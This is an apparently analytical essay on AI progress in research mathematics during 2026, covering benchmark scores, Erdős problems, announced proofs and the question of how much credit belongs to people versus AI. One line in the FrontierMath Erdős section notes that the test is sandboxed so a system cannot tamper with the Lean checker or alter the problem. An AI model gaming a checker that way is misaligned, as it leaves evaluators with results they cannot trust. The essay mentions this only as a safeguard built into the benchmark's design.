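The set had grown to 50 problems by the end of July 2026. AI systems solved the first one in March, but the number solved since then depends on who gets the credit. Until September, Epoch AI counted a problem as solved by AI only if the AI had worked entirely on its own, and it credited people with the rest. In August it applied this rule to the question of whether there is a polynomial with rational coefficients whose roots have exactly the symmetries of a particular group, M23. A team of people using AI had solved it. One of them said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between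 the human and the AI reasoning, so Epoch AI credited people.

A day later it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which a team of three people and Anthropic's Claude had found. On 16 September it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems on which AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and relabelled several problems. It suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis must choose between human and AI. This gives a higher count for the same results than including only autonomous solutions.

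Epoch AI has also removed problems from the set after reconsidering them. In March it removed one that an AI had already solved, because it had decided that no solution to the problem would be publishable in its own right. In July it removed another that it no longer considered notable enough. An early "first solution" to an open problem may therefore not be publishable.

### Erdős problems at \$300 each

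The hardest test here also comes closest to measuring publishable results directly. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that Thomas Bloom selected from the 652 problems still open on his website in August 2026, aiming for the most interesting and difficult. He included a problem only if a human solution would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal, so by his standard every success is publishable.

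The system gets one attempt, \$300 of computing and 72 hours of working time to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It has no internet access, but it can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Lean checks the proof in a separate container, so the system cannot cheat by changing the problem or tampering with the checker.

Adamczewski and Bloom tried five models. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and the others settled none. One of GPT-6 Astra's proofs concerns the sums you get by adding two different numbers from a set. From 1, 2 and 3 you get the sums 3, 4 and 5, and the primes dividing them are 2, 3 and 5. In 1934 Erdős and Paul Turán proved that for a set of $n$ numbers, the number of such primes grows at least as fast as $\log n$. Erdős later asked for a better bound, and GPT-6 Astra proved one that grows like $\sqrt{n}$. For a million numbers,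 ignoring constant factors, this raises the guaranteed minimum from about 14 primes to 1,000.

Two successes against none is weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than the other models. If two equally good models had two successes between them, both successes would come from the same model about half the time. The repeat attempts are stronger evidence, because GPT-6 Astra settled one of these two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four.

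In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, GPT-6 Astra settled three more conjectures, for a total of five. It also made 172 attempts on 56 others without settling any. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at more than \$220,000, compared with roughly \$20,000 for the official run. That is about \$44,000 for each of the five results, and about \$10,000 for each of the two in the official run.

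These are rare examples of prices that include the cost of failed attempts. Both are below the \$100,000 per paper that Litt and Besiroglu allowed in their bet, although Bloom's standard is publication in a high-level journal rather than in *Annals*.

People have since solved more of the conjectures with stronger systems or by other means, bringing the total to 17 of 68 by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI earlier that month. Because the total counts all solutions, whether or not AI was involved, it is not a score for any one system at \$300 per problem.

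### Why one system can score 97.6% and 3%

A score depends on the questions as much as on the system. The two FrontierMath tests differ in whether anyone has solved the questions, what the system has to produce, and how people chose the questions. Two other tests help separate the effects of these differences.

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures at random from recent arXiv papers. They gave each one to GPT-5.6 Sol, then gave those it failed to resolve to a stronger version, and any still unresolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. AI reviewers accepted 84% of these, but no experts checked them.

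| Test | Has someone solved the questions? | What the system must produce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Yes | An answer | 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra |
| First Proof, third batch | Yes, in at most 12 pages | A proof in prose | 70% for GPT-6 Astra |
| Random recent conjectures | Supposedly not | A proof or counterexample in prose | Proposed solutions to 62.5%, from three GPT models together |
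| FrontierMath Erdős | No | A proof in Lean for at most \$300 | 3% for GPT-6 Astra |

The drop from Tier 4 to First Proof is modest, so having to write a proof at research level explains only a small part of the gap. The problems being open doesn't explain much of it alone, since the random conjectures were supposedly open too, and the models proposed solutions to more than half of them. Many of those conjectures may have been easy. They had been published only months earlier, and perhaps nobody except the people who posed them had tried to solve them.

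Bloom's list is the opposite kind of sample. Most of its problems have received a great deal of attention over several decades. They had also remained unsolved through a wave of AI attempts on Erdős problems that began in 2025, so AI had probably already solved the problems that suited it best. Bloom estimated that AI had solved three to five problems of this calibre before he made the list. Adding those to the list as successes raises the rate from 3% to between 7% and 10%. That comparison favours AI, because nobody knows how many attempts or how much money the earlier solutions took.

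Requiring proofs in Lean lowers the score further. OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem is 18 pages long in prose, but a later Lean translation took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof used. A system could find a correct argument for one of Bloom's problems, then spend the rest of its \$300 budget failing to formalize the background results that the argument uses. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may therefore substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

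Not all of the Erdős problems are far out of reach. GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, a famous 1962 problem about networks, in one of three attempts, and that attempt cost \$363. The proof is surprisingly short and elegant, and counts orderings of a network's points in two different ways. Problems like this one cost only slightly more than the official budget allows, so a small improvement in the models could raise the score quite quickly.

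The Tier 4 score rose from 6% to almost 98% in fourteen months. If the Erdős score did the same from September 2026, it would reach that level in late 2027. This is a guess that the two scores will follow a similar curve. One reason to doubt it is that people had already answered every Tier 4 question, whereas some of the problems on Bloom's list could require mathematics that nobody will develop for decades.

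### What announced successes leave out

One can put numbers on Tao's complaint that people report their successes but not their failures. Suppose a system has $s$ successes and $f$ failures, and people hear about every success but only a fraction $r$ of the failures. The success rate they see is

$$\frac{s}{s+rf}$$

If nobody reports the failures, $r$ is zero and the system appears never to fail. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems and said it had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems in all. It therefore published manuscripts on about 9.3% of the problems the model attempted. If OpenAI had disclosed only one in ten of the other problems, the model would have seemed to succeed about 51% of the time.

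Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI expanded these evaluations after its existing mathematics benchmarks saturated. Open problems had in effect become the company's new benchmark, but the company chose, ran and reported that benchmark itself.

The 9.3% figure includes partial solutions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release within days in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to only special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs covered 42% of the 372, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. On these figures, full solutions would make up about 5.9% of the problems attempted, and results with complete Lean proofs about 3.9%. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

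The 9.3% figure may also understate the share of problems the model could solve. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. The model may have solved other problems among the 4,000 whose solutions were not worth a paper.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment, because they don't have the model, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises people to treat claims about a single agent solving a problem in one go "as unverified" until others can replicate them. His doubt is about how much help or computing the model had, which a Lean proof can't show.

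Selective reporting can also affect well-run tests. In First Proof's third batch, Anthropic's Siege submitted solutions to only five of the ten problems and got three right, which is 60% of its submissions but 30% of the problems. Declining to answer is good behaviour, since a wrong proof wastes an expert's time, but counting only the submissions doubles Siege's apparent success rate.

A count of solved problems can also exaggerate what a system has contributed. Of the counterexamples in Jenne and colleagues' sample that passed AI review in the first two rounds, about 60% were "off-the-shelf", meaning that any specialist would try them. One was a network with a single point. It may refute the conjecture as written, but the conjecture's authors had probably forgotten to exclude it. Such counterexamples are often useful as proofreading, but few journals would publish them.

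Epoch AI built its Open Problems set partly to show how common AI's successes are among problems that matter. In June 2026 it stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website. The fixed list still shows which problems remain unsolved, but not how many times anyone has tried them. The Erdős paper is more useful for estimating a success rate because it reports the failed attempts and their cost.

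### The research lag under several definitions

The table gives the research lag in months for three scores on Tier 4 and five possible research results. The lag is negative if the result came before the score. For the second result, the lag ends with a solution, which may not have been publishable. For the third, it ends with journal acceptance, so it includes the publication lag.

| Result | From 6% (July 2025) | From 48% (May 2026) | From 97.6% (September 2026) |
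|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of Fel's conjecture, later published (February 2026) | 7 | −3 | −7 |
| First solution to one of Epoch AI's Open Problems (March 2026) | 8 | −2 | −6 |
| First reported journal acceptances (May 2026) | 10 | 0 | −4 |
| 6% of mathematics preprints credit AI with a substantial contribution (August 2026) | 13 | 3 | −1 |
| One system settles half of the Erdős set at \$300 each (not by late October 2026) | More than 15 | More than 5 | More than 1 |

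The figure for preprints comes from Epoch AI's *AI in math*, which also found that the share acknowledging any use of AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. Part of that increase may be due to mathematicians becoming more willing to admit using AI. AI probably assisted with most of this work rather than producing it autonomously.

Depending on the definition, the lag between AI mastering the benchmarks and producing research results has so far ranged from minus seven months, meaning the research results came first, to more than fifteen months. Whether a forecast that research results would follow "within a year of AI mastering the benchmarks" was correct therefore also depends on the definition.

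The choice of benchmark matters as much as the choice of score. In July 2025, when the best score on Tier 4 was 6%, an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with 35 points out of 42. If mastering the benchmarks means winning Olympiad gold, the proof of Fel's conjecture came seven months after mastery, but if it means saturating Tier 4, the proof came seven months before. The 37-month figure from the "Benchmark Gap" market covers the time between a different pair of events, so it cannot be compared with any figure in the table.

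Negative lags are not as strange as they look. To saturate a benchmark, a system has to solve nearly every problem on it, while a first research result takes only one success on any open problem in the world. Suppose that a system has a chance of just one in a thousand of solving a given Erdős problem, and that its chances on different problems are independent. If somebody runs it on all 652 open problems on Bloom's list, the chance of at least one solution is

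$$1-0.999^{652}\approx 48\%$$

A system this weak would look useless on any test of fifty open problems, yet it would have an even chance of producing a result that makes headlines. The first result is therefore very weak evidence of how well the system does on a typical problem, and it can easily come before the system has mastered questions with known answers.

The table also mixes different systems. AxiomProver proved Fel's conjecture, but a different system reached 97.6% on Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra has both kinds of result. Epoch AI reported its first two Erdős solutions on 1 September, the same month as its Tier 4 score, so for this model the lag between saturating Tier 4 and settling a difficult open problem was roughly zero. A short lag makes sense, because if a model is good enough for both tests, its developers don't have to build anything new between them and the only delay is the time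 it takes someone to run them.

For forecasting, it would be better to compare a rate with a rate, such as by measuring the time between a system solving half of Tier 4 and a system settling half of the Erdős set under its official rules. The best Tier 4 score was just short of half in May 2026 and reached half by September. No system had settled half of the Erdős set by 29 October, when solutions from all sources covered only a quarter of it. By this measure, the research lag is positive and still growing.

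## What AI systems have proved, and how much they did alone

Any measure of the research lag assumes that the final result is real research and that a machine produced it. By November 2026 it was hard to dispute that some AI results were real research, because leading mathematicians had judged them good enough for any journal, though journals may take years to make their own judgments. Whether a machine produced the results is harder to settle, because the companies that announce them hold most of the evidence about how their systems found them.

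### The first open problems

In 2025 people began running AI systems on the open problems in Thomas Bloom's Erdős database, and the systems solved some of them. Bloom writes in Alon et al. that the solved problems were much easier than the famous ones. The successes led some people to assume that all of Erdős's problems were trivial and untried, so in April 2026 Bloom published a slightly tongue-in-cheek list of the top ten. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually, and an OpenAI model solved one a month after the list appeared.

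In December 2025, GPT-5 answered a question from Johannes Schmitt that was closer to a specialist's ordinary research. Geometers attach certain numbers to families of curves, and each number depends on a list of exponents. Schmitt asked which lists make the number largest, and the answer is those whose exponents are as equal as possible. Schmitt chose the question, and The Decoder reported that GPT-5 answered it without human help, though the article's headline included the word "allegedly".

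Timothy Gowers wrote in May 2026 that no AI-generated proof before the unit distance result had come close to the standard of the *Annals of Mathematics*.

### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős's own best arrangement, a suitably scaled square grid, gives about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ such pairs, where $c$ is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. He offered \$300 for an answer in 1982 and later raised the prize to \$500. Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

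The points of Erdős's grid are the numbers $x+yi$, where $x$ and $y$ are integers and $i$ is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, the prime 5 factors as $(2+i)(2-i)$. Dividing the first factor by the second gives $(3+4i)/5$, which is one unit from zero because $3^2+4^2=5^2$. In a fine enough grid, nearly every point therefore has a neighbour one unit away in that direction. Each prime that factors this way gives more directions, and Erdős got his bound by using more and more of these primes.

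The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. In a larger system, one prime can break into many pairs of factors. If there are $f$ pairs, there are $2^f$ ways to choose one factor from each, and a counting argument shows that enough of these choices lead to numbers one unit from zero. The construction then gives a set of at most $A^f$ points with at least $\frac12 B^f$ unit distances, where $A$ and $B$ stay the same as $f$ grows. If such a set has $n$ points, it has at least

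$$\tfrac12\,n^{\log B/\log A}$$

unit distances. When $B$ is larger than $A$, the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, and the conjecture is false.

Making $B$ larger than $A$ requires number systems that grow without limit while their root discriminant, a measure of complexity, stays bounded. In the 1960s, Golod and Shafarevich showed how to build such systems, and later mathematicians published a stronger version than the model needed. The model's contribution was to look for a counterexample, let the number system grow, and work out in full how to combine the known results.

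Mathematicians then improved the proof. The model had used many different primes, and Will Sawin noticed that a single prime would be enough if the argument used high powers of its factors. Their version gives an exponent about $6\times10^{-38}$ above 1. With that exponent, a set needs roughly $10^{5\times10^{36}}$ points before the extra factor reaches 2. The size of that number doesn't matter for the conjecture, which is about what happens as $n$ grows without limit.

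Alon and colleagues write that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition. They do not give the computing cost.

Gowers wrote that if a person had submitted this paper to *Annals* and the editors had asked for his quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". Jacob Tsimerman, who announced two months later that he was joining OpenAI, would have accepted it for any journal. Litt called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. Bloom was a little less enthusiastic. He thinks it shows that number theory can contribute much more to such questions than people suspected, but provides no powerful new geometric tools.

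Melanie Matchett Wood found that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work, a fault that a referee would probably have wanted corrected. Mathematicians would assume that a person who left out these references did not know about the work, but this is harder to assume of a model that was probably trained on all of it.

### From unit distances to sums and products

Within about a week, people adapted the method to another of Erdős's questions, the sum-product conjecture, which he made with Endre Szemerédi. The conjecture is that if you count the different sums and the different products you can make from two numbers in a large set, at least one of the counts is always close to the maximum. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 give only 19 sums but 42 products, while the first ten powers of 2 give 19 products but 55 sums, the most that any ten numbers can give.

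*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) lists two preprints that claim to disprove it, one from May and one from July. Both credit GPT-5.5 Pro, which the public could use.

The numbers from 1 to $N$ have somewhat fewer products than the maximum, but among ordinary whole numbers the shortfall is too small to refute the conjecture. The method might carry over because a small shortfall can multiply each time the number system is enlarged, much as the unit distances did. This is a clear case of AI-assisted work. An AI system had found the original idea, and people working with a weaker one applied it to another problem.

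### July and August

A simple map that fits the Jacobian conjecture sends $(x,y)$ to $(x+y^2,\,y)$. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches small regions, is 1 everywhere. As the conjecture predicts, it has a polynomial inverse, which subtracts the square of the second coordinate from the first.

Jin and colleagues credit the July 2026 counterexample jointly to Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5, which does not show how much each contributed. The counterexample uses three variables, and it also refutes the conjecture for every larger number, since one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged. It does not settle the two-variable case.

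OpenAI's ten results, from its Astra model, followed on 1 August and covered several areas of mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to Jin and colleagues, OpenAI reported that Astra had "resolved or substantially advanced" the ten problems, so some of the results may be partial. The announcement still impressed Litt enough that he conceded his bet within days.

Around the same time, an unreleased version of Claude made progress on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these nontrivial zeros lie on the line and are simple, meaning that the function passes through zero there without flattening out. Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. Howlett, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve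 math’s hardest problem*, called this significant progress on a related problem. The later proof of the hypothesis did not make Claude's August theorem redundant, because all the nontrivial zeros could lie on the line without being simple.

### Navier–Stokes

The Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations asks whether a fluid flow that starts out smooth can break down after a finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point. The official statement accepts several kinds of answer, including a breakdown under a smooth outside force. OpenAI announced on 8 September that its agents had resolved a version with an outside force. That is presumably why some writers say the Millennium problem has been solved and others say only one version has.

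Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released papers the same day on how a smooth outside force can make solutions of some fluid equations break down. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". The dispute is about credit, and neither man's account shows how much mathematical direction OpenAI's agents received. But the papers suggest that experts were already close to such results.

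This result also had the highest reported cost, at many millions of dollars. A Cambridge team later found that OpenAI's paper and its Lean code do not match. Anders Hansen, who led the team, thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI. Ten days later, Pagel (2026) still called their result a "claimed solution" in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

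### The October announcements

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of 6 October included three proofs that the company soon withdrew and a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the line down the middle of a certain strip, while the quasi-Riemann hypothesis says only that they are all at least some fixed distance from the strip's edges. This weaker statement still gives a much better bound than was previously known on how far the primes can depart from their expected distribution.

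Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers, said that if a human had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, "it would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" (quoted in Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*). Human experts had worked through this AI proof, unlike other recent ones, by the time Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) appeared on 19 October, so their praise is more informative than first reactions to a press release.

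The release also included a separate proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. These hypothetical zeros would belong to relatives of the zeta function called L-functions, and would lie about as far from the line as zeros could. Andrew Granville, who had spent decades trying to rule them out, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the proof was in some ways more emotional for him than the quasi-Riemann result. Revue21's *Maths et IA* reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a French Fields medallist, said on the radio the day after the release that it had made him cry and that OpenAI had "annihilated" his field of research.

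Strong praise for a few results does not show that the typical manuscript is publishable. OpenAI published only what it judged significant, and outside experts have concentrated on the most spectacular claims. The 722 manuscripts could include dozens of excellent papers and hundreds that a good specialist journal would reject.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results:

- **The Kakeya conjecture.** Imagine a set that contains a needle pointing in every direction. It can have zero volume, but the conjecture is that it must still be full-dimensional in a precise sense. Mathematicians had proved this in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claimed a proof for every dimension.
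- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** Suppose you have $n$ yes-or-no choices and a list of rules that each involve at most three of them. Trying every combination takes up to $2^n$ attempts. Cleverer methods exist, but the hypothesis is that their running time must still grow exponentially in $n$. OpenAI claimed to have disproved it. Even if the disproof is right, the resulting methods could be too slow to use in practice.
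- **Yang–Mills existence.** Yang–Mills theory underpins particle physics, and a Millennium Prize Problem asks for a rigorous mathematical construction of it. The problem also asks for a proof of a "mass gap", which means that the theory's lightest particle has positive mass. OpenAI claimed only the existence part.

OpenAI released the model's output on the Kakeya and Exponential Time problems. It withheld the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Until others can read the proof, the announcement is evidence of little beyond OpenAI's confidence. The other two results deserve more weight because experts can look for errors in them.

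### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's announcement of 20 November surprised even mathematicians who had followed these developments. Jonathan Keating of Oxford, who had never expected to see the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime, told Hindustan Times that the new result was "several orders of magnitude more shocking". In September, Richard Schwartz, who had contributed a problem to First Proof, published a gloomy short story in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in 2035.

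The result matters partly because mathematicians have proved a great deal by assuming the Riemann hypothesis is true. Hector Pasten told Scientific American that a proof that people understood would also complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

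The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the proof. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Alpöge proved a more general form that covers Dirichlet L-functions, which track primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. It does not cover all the wider families of functions with similar conjectures.

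By Alpöge's account, this proof was AI-assisted. He started from Stepanov's argument, which uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times reports that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. By the end, Claude was using mathematics that Alpöge did not know well. According to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?*, he admits to limited mastery of the theory of higher-rank automorphic forms. He also warned that his description of Claude's part, which relied on a machine-written summary, might make no sense.

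People supplied much of the direction at the start of the project but apparently little of the detail at the end, so a single label would be too crude. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared Alpöge to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a press report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces. The announcement did not specify which version of Claude Alpöge used. It was also unclear how much computing the proof took, according to Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*.

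A person may also have nearly proved the hypothesis alone. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on a different approach for almost 12 years without AI. An incomplete draft of his proof, about 900 pages long, came out on the same day as Alpöge's. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, finds it credible and sees no major gaps, but Masullo says it is not fit for submission. If his argument is correct, an exceptional human could have proved the hypothesis without AI, and the AI's main advantage was speed.

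### From AI-assisted to autonomous

The table uses "autonomous" in the narrow sense, for results where people supplied only the problem. It orders the cases roughly from the most human input to the least, with the unclear ones in the middle.

| Result | Date | Known human part | Disclosed cost | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | Starting ideas and direction | Unknown | AI-assisted |
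| Sum-product conjecture | May 2026 | Adaptation of a known method | Unknown | AI-assisted |
| Jacobian conjecture | July 2026 | Alpöge worked with Claude, in unclear proportions | Unknown | Probably AI-assisted |
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's version | 8 September 2026 | Choice of problem; direction unclear | Reportedly many millions of dollars | Unclear |
| Kakeya, Exponential Time, Yang–Mills | 26 October 2026 | Unclear | Unknown | Unclear |
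| OpenAI's ten results | 1 August 2026 | Choice of problems; other input unclear | Under \$2,000 each, not counting failures | Possibly autonomous |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | 6 October 2026 | Choice of problems and of results to publish; other input unclear | Unknown | Possibly autonomous |
| Schmitt's question | December 2025 | The question | Unknown | Autonomous, on The Decoder's account |
| Unit distance problem | 20 May 2026 | The question, then editing | Unknown | Autonomous, on OpenAI's account |

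The most famous theorem here also has the best-documented human contribution, but that doesn't show that harder results needed more human help. Alpöge wrote an unusually personal account of what he did, whereas a company that wants to show off its model has less reason to describe its employees' work. A lack of recorded human help is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

A prompt can contribute a lot to a mathematical result. Before May 2026, "look for a counterexample" would have been a valuable hint for the unit distance problem. Arul Shankar took the model's focus on counterexamples as a sign of good intuition, a willingness to try long shots, a liking for constructions, or some mixture of these. If the prompt had suggested that focus, some of the credit would belong to whoever wrote it. Alon and colleagues describe the run as free of human intervention but do not reproduce the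 prompt.

Outsiders can't test an unreleased model with a different prompt either, but this matters less when a public model soon does similar work. Many of the preprints in Jin and colleagues' list name models that anyone could use. One claims a proof, with help from OpenAI's Codex, of the cycle double cover conjecture from 1973. Under this conjecture, any network that stays connected when any single link is cut has a collection of loops that covers every link exactly twice. Jin and colleagues did not check the claim, but outsiders can try to reproduce the result.

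Other mathematicians have already used public models to rework OpenAI's proof about Landau–Siegel zeros. Ben Green of Oxford used conversations with Astra to obtain a version that Terence Tao called "particularly elegant". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the proof to three pages. By the narrow definition this work is AI-assisted, because people steered it, although Green says of his version that "no human originality is claimed". These reworkings are only a limited test of what the public models can find alone, since they started from an existing proof.

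In nearly every case, people chose the problem. That contribution was small for the unit distance problem, which Erdős had made famous and anybody could have picked. It was larger for the October manuscripts, because somebody assembled about 4,000 problems that a model could plausibly solve. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician doubts that current AI would have asked the questions that led to compressed sensing, the mathematics that makes modern MRI scans fast. The results in the table can't test that claim, because people supplied the questions.

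### Are counterexamples easier?

When Gowers first heard about the unit distance result, he thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned that the model had disproved it, which was "a big relief". He could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky, whereas a proof would have seemed to require a major new idea. Bloom was also less surprised once he knew that the result was a construction.

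This distinction holds for some results. The Jacobian counterexample is a single map, and a computer can confirm it in moments. A system that searched cleverly through enough maps could have found it without deeply understanding why the conjecture fails.

It fits the unit distance result less well. No search could have found those sets of points by listing them, because the advantage only appears at sizes far beyond anything a computer could store. The model had to prove that an infinite sequence of sets with the right property exists, which is a general theorem even though it refutes a conjecture. Navier–Stokes is similar, because proving that a breakdown occurs takes a long argument about every moment before it.

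Later results have weakened the view that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. The quasi-Riemann proof, the result on Landau–Siegel zeros and the Riemann hypothesis all rule something out in infinitely many cases, so a lucky example could not have settled them. All three came within six months of Gowers's relief. He had said only that he could imagine luck explaining the May result, and he bet at the time that progress would continue.

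The part of Bloom's objection that concerns value has held up better than the rest. Mathematicians had hoped that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would bring new geometric tools, which a counterexample couldn't do. But a proof may also fail to provide useful tools if nobody can extract its ideas. The value of the Riemann proof by this standard will depend on what mathematicians learn from it.

### AI in ordinary papers

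Most mathematicians don't work on problems this famous. To see how widely they were using AI, Jin and colleagues collected all 32,944 mathematics preprints posted on arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. They used a GPT model to find passages in which authors disclosed using AI. They counted a use as substantive if AI helped with proofs, formulating problems, formalization or other research. Help with language, code or references did not count.

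| Share of mathematics preprints | March 2026 | 1–20 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any disclosed use of AI | 4.75% | 24.14% |
| Substantive use | 1.39% | 14.09% |
| Help with constructing a proof | 0.95% | 9.92% |

Epoch AI's survey found nearly the same share for any AI use in August, about 25%, but only 6% for substantial contributions, less than half the substantive share in the table. The gap is probably because Jin and colleagues count smaller contributions, such as helping to formalize a proof that people had found, as substantive. Both studies miss authors who used AI without disclosing it.

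AI use differed greatly between fields. Over the whole period, 11.7% of combinatorics papers disclosed substantive use, compared with 2.2% of papers on partial differential equations, the field that includes Navier–Stokes. In algebraic geometry, where Litt had found models weak in January, the share was 6.5%, slightly above the 5.2% average. This is some evidence that the weakness had lessened by the summer, although an algebraic geometer could get useful help from a model that was still much better at combinatorics.

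The papers with substantive AI use mention 717 named open problems, and the GPT model classified 510 of them (71%) as fully resolved. About two-thirds of those resolutions were proofs and the rest disproofs, so ordinary papers don't suggest that AI mostly finds counterexamples either. The 71% is not a success rate, because failed attempts rarely become papers.

Jin and colleagues list the 50 oldest "resolved" problems for which they had a date, and at least four of them had been settled before 2026. The Ramanujan–Nagell theorem was proved in 1948 and Grothendieck's vanishing theorem in 1957. Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai disproved Borsuk's conjecture in 1993, and Jared Lichtman proved the Erdős primitive set conjecture in 2022. The new papers on these problems may well still contain something worthwhile, such as a Lean version, a simpler proof or a sharper result. The list also includes the sum-product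 conjecture twice. A model assigned the "resolved" labels based on what authors wrote about their own work, so the number of newly solved problems is probably well below 510.

The study shows other signs of haste. It lists the average paper's length as 1.93 pages and about 106,000 characters, which cannot both be right. Hand-checking of the classifications was still unfinished when the study was posted. I trust the rapid growth, which Epoch AI also found, much more than the exact counts.

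Disclosures like these rarely show whether a model found a proof on its own, since authors who thank a model for help with a proof may have given it the main idea or only the question. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models can now produce a decent result, and sometimes an excellent one, within an hour and with "minimal or no intervention" from a mathematician. They made this judgment on 5 October, the day before OpenAI released its manuscripts.

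## Can mathematicians check and understand the proofs?

A model that can produce a decent result within an hour can write proofs faster than anyone can read them. As such results arrived in 2026, some mathematicians came to think that machines now find proofs quickly and that the pace depends on how fast people can check and understand them. This third view fits neither the case for a short delay nor the case for a long one. It mainly concerns the publication lag, since checking begins only once a proof exists.

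Tao calls the problem "proof indigestion" and expects it at every stage. AI systems could produce proofs faster than people can verify them, and verified proofs could accumulate faster than anyone writes readable versions. Volunteer referees could then receive more readable papers than they can review, and journals could publish more than mathematicians can work into textbooks. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, three days after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, Tao said that more "blind optimization" of problem solving alone is "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics", according to the Indian Express. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide explorers but aren't their destination. He thinks that people can learn more from failed attempts and partial progress than from the final solution, and that they may never make those attempts if a machine solves the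 problem first.

The Navier–Stokes result is the best-documented example. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents worked on it for 88 hours. Formalizing and verifying the proof took another 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Two weeks after the release, the Fields medallist James Maynard told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said, "The paper is not written for humans." He complained that it doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones, though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Hindustan Times reports that Kevin Buzzard said at a Royal Society meeting in late October that the AI laboratories were doing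 only one part of the job.

### What a proof is for

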